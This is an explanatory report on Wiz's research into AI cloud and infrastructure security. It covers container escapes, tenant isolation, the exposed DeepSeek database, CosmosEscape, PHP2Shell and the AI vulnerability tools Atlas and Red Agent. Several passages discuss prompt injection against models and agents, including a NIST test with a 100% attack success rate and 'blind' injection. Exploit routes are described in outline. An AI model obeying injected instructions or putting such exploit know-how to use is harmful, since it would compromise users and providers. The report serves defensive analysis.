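Some press coverage of the Black Hat talk confuses its subject, the 2024 flaw CVE-2024-0132, with NVIDIAScape. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) connects the talk with NVIDIA's July 2025 advisory and an estimate that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable, but both concern NVIDIAScape. SC Media reported that the estimate came from Wiz's analysis of more than 100,000 cloud environments. In the talk, NVIDIAScape's CVE number appears only on a closing slide, as a preview of the team's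 next project. The results at Replicate and DigitalOcean are evidence about the 2024 flaw, not NVIDIAScape. Wiz's post on NVIDIAScape shows the escape on a single vulnerable host and doesn't describe an attack on any provider.

SiliconANGLE also quoted Ben-Sasson as saying that "any provider of cloud services was vulnerable to our attack." That claim is too strong for either flaw, since neither affected every configuration.

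### The case for a stronger barrier

The team's main advice to designers was to "assume a vulnerability" and put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers rather than rely on containers alone. Containers on one host share its kernel and its helper programs, including the toolkit. If each customer has a separate virtual machine with the toolkit inside it, an escape like those shown in the talks reaches only that customer's virtual machine.

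Wiz had set out the reasoning earlier in PEACH, a framework for reviewing tenant isolation. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* starts from how complex the part of the service open to customers is, whether customers share it, and what kind of barrier surrounds it. The name then covers five tests of how well the provider has built that barrier, which Wiz defines roughly as follows:

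- Privilege: customers and host machines have only the permissions they need.
- Encryption: each customer's data has its own key.
- Authentication: each customer's link to the system that manages the service uses its own verified key.
- Connectivity: machines can't connect to one another unless the customers involved have approved it.
- Hygiene: the provider clears away stray passwords, software and logs that could help an intruder.

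Paperspace's powerful node credentials would fail the privilege test, and Replicate's queue password, which could be read from a node, looks like a failure of hygiene. According to Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation*, a well-built virtual machine is suitable for a service of any complexity, but a container alone is usually adequate only for a simple one. An AI-as-a-service provider that runs any program a customer uploads is far from simple, so by this standard it needs more than containers.

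PEACH also shows that a virtual machine is not enough by itself. As far as Wiz could tell, Cosmos DB ran each customer's notebook in a container inside a virtual machine when the team found ChaosDB. The attack still worked because the virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate, one key protected many customers' credentials, and the network restrictions applied only inside the container, where an attacker could remove them. The Azure attack of 2021 succeeded for a similar reason.

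Stronger isolation costs money. Wiz accepts that providers have limited budgets, warns against "over-isolation", and suggests duplicating the most complex shared parts first. The costs are higher for AI, where providers share GPUs among customers to save money. vCluster's *NVIDIAScape* lists the drawbacks of virtual machines as extra overhead, lower performance, and difficulties with drivers and with connecting GPUs. vCluster has an interest in making virtual machines sound unattractive, because it sells a container-based alternative, which it says blocked the NVIDIAScape attack. The drawbacks are plausible, but only independent measurements would show how large they are.

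The Black Hat slides also recommended gVisor, Google's software for running containers more safely by giving them a substitute for much of the host's kernel. However, Wiz had confirmed in its technical post on CVE-2024-0132 that the flaw affected gVisor too, and that host files could appear inside the protected container. The final step to a full takeover needed adjusting on some Linux systems. gVisor may still be a good defence against attacks on the kernel, but this flaw was in a program running on the host, outside gVisor's protection. In July 2026, Wiz's *Atlas* reported that the company's AI agent had found more than 200 flaws across a group of projects that included gVisor, though Wiz gave no separate figure for gVisor.

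Virtual machines have flaws as well. In the same month, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) described a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, that let an attacker escape a virtual machine and take control of the host. Providers would still have had some protection if they ran each customer's container inside a separate virtual machine, because an attacker would normally have had to break out of the container first.

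## Exposed data, a threat model for AI development, and AI-assisted research

Some of the team's best-known findings about AI companies were exposures, meaning that the data was already open to anyone who came across it. Escaping a container, by contrast, takes a good deal of skill and a technical flaw that lets an attacker past a barrier. An exposure is usually easier to fix than such a flaw, but its owner may not know it exists.

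### The DeepSeek database

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just become famous for R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost. Wiz checked which parts of DeepSeek's systems an outsider could reach. Communications of the ACM quoted Gal Nagli, then an external exposure researcher at Wiz, on the result.

The researchers first listed DeepSeek's public web addresses. According to Wiz, there were about 30, and most looked harmless, including the chatbot, a status page and some documentation. The team then looked for services other than ordinary websites and found that two of the addresses led to a ClickHouse database. ClickHouse is a free program for storing and analysing large amounts of data, often logs. The database required no password, and the team found it within minutes.

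The database came with a web page for typing in queries, so the researchers could list its tables from a browser. One table held over a million log entries, going back to January 6, 2025. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found the database had full control of it and could have read, changed or deleted the data. Depending on the settings, an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server.

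Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz published its account on January 29, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days later.

Wiz wrote that its researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, though they must have seen some entries to describe them. That restraint was proper, but it leaves the scale of the exposure uncertain. The figure of a million log lines is not a count of conversations, and Wiz didn't say how many users were affected. Readers also can't tell from the date of the oldest entry when the database became public, or whether somebody else had found it first.

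In *Scan for Good*, Luttwak and Nagli (2026) reported that an unnamed "leading AI training-data platform" lacked proper access controls. An attacker could have leaked or altered customers' training data and projects through an injection attack, which makes a database treat the attacker's input as part of a query. Altered data is arguably worse than leaked data, since a customer might train a model on it without noticing. An AI system found the problem, and Wiz's researchers then confirmed it.

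### Where an AI product can be attacked

At RSAC in March 2026, Segev and Ben-Sasson drew on two years of such findings. Before the talk, Dark Reading's *Lessons From AI Hacking* (2026) described their work as a threat assessment covering five layers of the AI stack. A threat assessment, or threat model, describes what an attacker could target and how. A short summary of the recording in Positive Technologies' *RSAC 2026 video recordings are already online!* (2026) names three dangers: data leaks from misconfigured cloud tokens, tampering with message queues, and pickle files that run code. These probably correspond to the team's findings at Microsoft, Replicate and Hugging Face.

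The fullest public outline of the team's thinking is in Ben-Sasson and Riancho's older slides, from Black Hat 2025, which sort the team's AI findings into four groups. The table lists these groups in an order that roughly follows the stages of building an AI product. The RSAC talk may have divided the subject differently.

| Group in the 2025 slides | The team's cases | Who has to fix the problem |
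|---|---|---|
| AI data sharing | Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak | The organisation that shared the data |
| AI infrastructure (servers and libraries) | Ollama, Redis, NVIDIA Triton, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | The software's maker, then everyone who has installed it |
| AI cloud (AI-as-a-service) | Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core | The provider |
| AI services for end users | DeepSeek | The company that runs the service |

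**Data sharing.** Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models with a download link. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link opened the entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords and over 30,000 internal messages. The first version of the link went online in July 2020, and a later one was valid until 2051. Microsoft disabled the link in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, and told customers that none of their data was involved (Fortune, 2023).

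The link also allowed visitors to overwrite files. The models were in a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have added malicious code to them to attack other researchers who trusted the source and later downloaded and ran them.

**Infrastructure software.** Ollama is a program for running AI models on one's own machines. In 2024, Wiz found a flaw in Ollama (CVE-2024-37032) that let attackers run code remotely, and thousands of installations were reachable from the internet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). NVIDIA Triton is an inference server, which receives requests and runs a trained model to answer them. A flaw in either program can affect every organisation that uses it, as with the Container Toolkit.

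**AI cloud and AI services.** The cloud group covers failures of tenant isolation at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. At DeepSeek, a database containing users' chats was open to the whole internet, so no isolation had to fail.

### Whether AI security is mainly infrastructure security

At Black Hat in 2025, Ben-Sasson told SiliconANGLE that "AI security is first and foremost infrastructure security." Dark Reading reported that Segev made a similar point before the RSAC talk and advised concentrating on the systems that train, run and host AI rather than on prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, text supplied to a model, such as instructions hidden in a web page, makes it behave in a way its developer did not intend.

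The four groups have no separate category for prompt injection or other attacks on a model's behaviour. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) covers several of these attacks. A jailbreak exploits odd cases or false patterns in what a model has learned. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, the training process or the tests meant to catch mistakes. Good passwords and strong tenant isolation may make some tampering harder, but they don't stop a model from following a bad instruction that reaches it through a permitted route.

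Decent evidence supports Ben-Sasson's view. After the October 2026 break-ins at AI developer platforms, Read and McCarthy tracked some of the stolen keys. Within 30 minutes of one theft, someone was testing stolen keys from several organisations. Four days later, one key's new user began using it heavily, making about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours, and about 90% of them succeeded. The thief didn't need to trick a model, because the key gave access to it.

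Infrastructure failures can also look like model failures. The University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* describes tests of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. The tests turned up 16 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. Some exposed one user's private prompt to another, and others corrupted the answers to unrelated questions without warning.

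However, the best-known ranking of risks puts prompt injection first. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes this list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that prompt injection came top for the third time in August 2026, although it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones become public.

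That may be true, but it is hard to test. A low count could mean that defences are good or that the danger is smaller than practitioners believe. The count also doesn't prove Ben-Sasson right, because OWASP also found that misinformation, which concerns a model's output, ranks among the top risks by incidents. The list covers applications, so it was not meant to compare prompt injection with a break-in at a cloud provider.

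The stronger objection is that prompt injection has no patch, whereas NVIDIA could fix the Container Toolkit and release a patched version. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. At the same Black Hat where Ben-Sasson spoke, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST reported a 100% success rate in a test of hostile prompts against AI agents, which are programs that let a model act on its own.

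*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which draws on Wiz's own monitoring, lists both attacks on internet-facing servers that connect models to tools and "blind" prompt injection against agent software.

The two sides are closer on defence than the slogans suggest. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past a model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. This resembles the team's advice to assume that a container will fail, and setting those limits is largely infrastructure work. But the limits can't prevent a wrong or harmful answer that stays within them.

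So Ben-Sasson's claim is good advice about where AI companies have been careless, but it is too strong as a ranking of all the risks. Wiz sells infrastructure security and its researchers look for infrastructure flaws, so they would be unlikely to find much else. The claim may also become less accurate as companies give agents more access, because a manipulated model can then do more damage even if the servers underneath have no flaws. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model too many tools, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

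### Atlas

By 2026 the team was using AI in its own research as well as attacking the companies that provide it. Its main tool is Atlas, which searches source code for unknown vulnerabilities. Wiz describes four stages:

1. **Mapping.** Atlas works out where outside input enters a program, which paths it can take and which dangerous operations it could reach. It relies on a graph of how the code's parts call one another and pass data, not just on reading the files.
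2. **Hunting.** Several AI agents search separately, each with its own theories about how an attacker could trigger a weakness.
3. **Challenging.** One agent argues that a suspected flaw is exploitable, another argues that it isn't, and a third decides. Atlas then merges duplicate reports.
4. **Proving.** Atlas sets up a working copy of the software and runs the input that should trigger the flaw.

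Ordinary code moves the work from one stage to the next. Wiz found that the best models were excellent at narrow tasks but much less reliable when they had to manage a long investigation themselves. It also found that changes that seemed sensible to experienced researchers often had no effect or made the results worse, so the team tested every change against a fixed set of examples. Different models handle different stages, and Wiz replaces them as better ones appear.

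Atlas scored 90.9% on CyberGym, a public benchmark, which put it in first place when Wiz announced it in July 2026. CyberGym gives a system the description of a known vulnerability and the relevant code, then checks whether the system can produce an input that triggers it. The score measures how well Atlas reproduces flaws others have already found. Someone looking for a new flaw has no description, doesn't know which part of the code to examine, and can't be sure one exists.

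Wiz itself makes this point and calls discovery the harder problem. The better evidence that Atlas can discover flaws is the 200 or more new ones it found in heavily reviewed open-source projects, each with a working demonstration. That figure doesn't show how many flaws Atlas missed or how much it cost to find each one.

An early version also helped a Wiz researcher find a critical flaw in GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code. The discovery earned the largest bounty GitHub had ever paid.

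### CosmosEscape

Early Atlas also took part in the research behind *One Key to Rule Them All*, the Black Hat 2026 talk about Cosmos DB, a managed database the team had already broken into with ChaosDB in 2021.

Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains the new route. Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages, including Gremlin, which is designed for data about networks and relationships. Microsoft's software turned each Gremlin query into program code and ran it under restrictions. An odd error message made the researchers suspect that Microsoft had written its own Gremlin engine, and they thought its restrictions might be weak. They bypassed these restrictions with a programming feature that lets code inspect and call other code while it runs.

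This gave them control of a gateway, a machine that handled queries for many tenants. To reach a customer's database, the gateway used a signing key to fetch that customer's primary key. The signing key could fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. An attacker with the signing key could also search a directory of accounts for a particular organisation. The exposed databases included those that customers had closed off from the internet and those behind Microsoft Teams and Copilot.

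Wiz reported the flaw on November 20, 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point two days later. Removing the master key took until July 2026 because the gateway depended on it. Microsoft searched its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* pointed out that neither company had said when the flaw first appeared or what period the logs covered, which makes Microsoft's finding difficult to judge.

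In its account of the flaw, Wiz wrote that an early version of Atlas "assisted" the research. In its announcement of Atlas, published the same month, it gave the tool "a key role". Wiz did not say in either post which steps the AI performed, and its account of the attack reads like ordinary human investigation, so the safest conclusion is that the AI helped by an unknown amount. The post about the flaw credits Avrahami, Tzadik, Ohfeld, Shustin, Ben-Sasson and Noam Malron, but not Maman, who gave the talk with Avrahami.

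### PHP2Shell

The team was more specific about PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari, Ohfeld and Tomer Schwartz, 2026) described flaws in PHP itself, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia and every site that runs on WordPress. The flaws could let a stranger take over a server or read passwords and keys from its memory. The team published on October 21, the day PHP released a fix.

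The flaws lie in how PHP recovers from a fatal error, such as running out of memory. When a request ended unexpectedly, PHP could leave damaged data behind, and a later request could reuse it. Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

Exploiting these flaws was much harder than spotting the basic mistake. An attacker had to combine several of them and use repeated testing to adjust the attack to how each target arranges its memory. Tzadik and colleagues wrote that this was close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that frontier AI models let them build and adapt working attacks on several applications within hours. They demonstrated takeovers of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for running websites.

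The post's title credits AI with uncovering the vulnerabilities. In the text, the authors wrote that AI helped them find and fix the flaws, but their most detailed claims are about turning them into working attacks. They also thanked OpenAI and the security company Calif for work on discovery, so Wiz did not find the flaws alone.

If those claims hold more widely, PHP2Shell weakens a common excuse for postponing security fixes. Companies often delay fixing a flaw because it looks too difficult to exploit, but AI may be able to do the difficult part in an afternoon.

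### Red Agent and Scan for Good

Atlas reads source code, while Nagli's Red Agent tests systems that are already running. Many serious weaknesses in running systems come from combinations of settings, permissions and forgotten services that each look harmless alone. Red Agent's testing is close to the work Nagli did by hand as a bug bounty hunter.

A case at Snowflake, a data and AI company, illustrates Red Agent's speed. On June 18, 2026, Snowflake added an automated task to one of its public code repositories on GitHub. A fault in the task let anyone make it run commands by opening a bug report with a specially written title. Without human help, Red Agent found the fault five days later, exploited it and confirmed that it gave access to sensitive data in Snowflake's internal issue tracker, according to Poireault (2026) in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*. Nagli noted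 that GitHub's AI-assisted scan had examined the same change and missed the problem. Snowflake, which had invited outside testing through a disclosure programme, fixed the task the day Wiz reported the fault and found no sign of unauthorised access.

In September 2026 Luttwak and Nagli announced Scan for Good, which offers this kind of testing to hospitals, public services, charities and other organisations that can't easily pay for it. Google DeepMind is a partner. The programme uses Red Agent and other internal tools where it has authorisation, and human researchers check the results before Wiz contacts the organisation. Luttwak and Nagli reported that it had already led to hundreds of exposures being fixed.

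Many of their examples are as simple as the DeepSeek one. A national archive had left an administrator's key on a public web server, which would have let anyone read, change or delete 8.8 million files. A town's public data service exposed health and financial details of roughly 5,000 elderly residents, and Wiz confirmed the problem without downloading the records in bulk.

Attackers seem to be automating too. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents in the October break-ins, according to Read and McCarthy. An exposed database that once went unnoticed for months may now be found much sooner.
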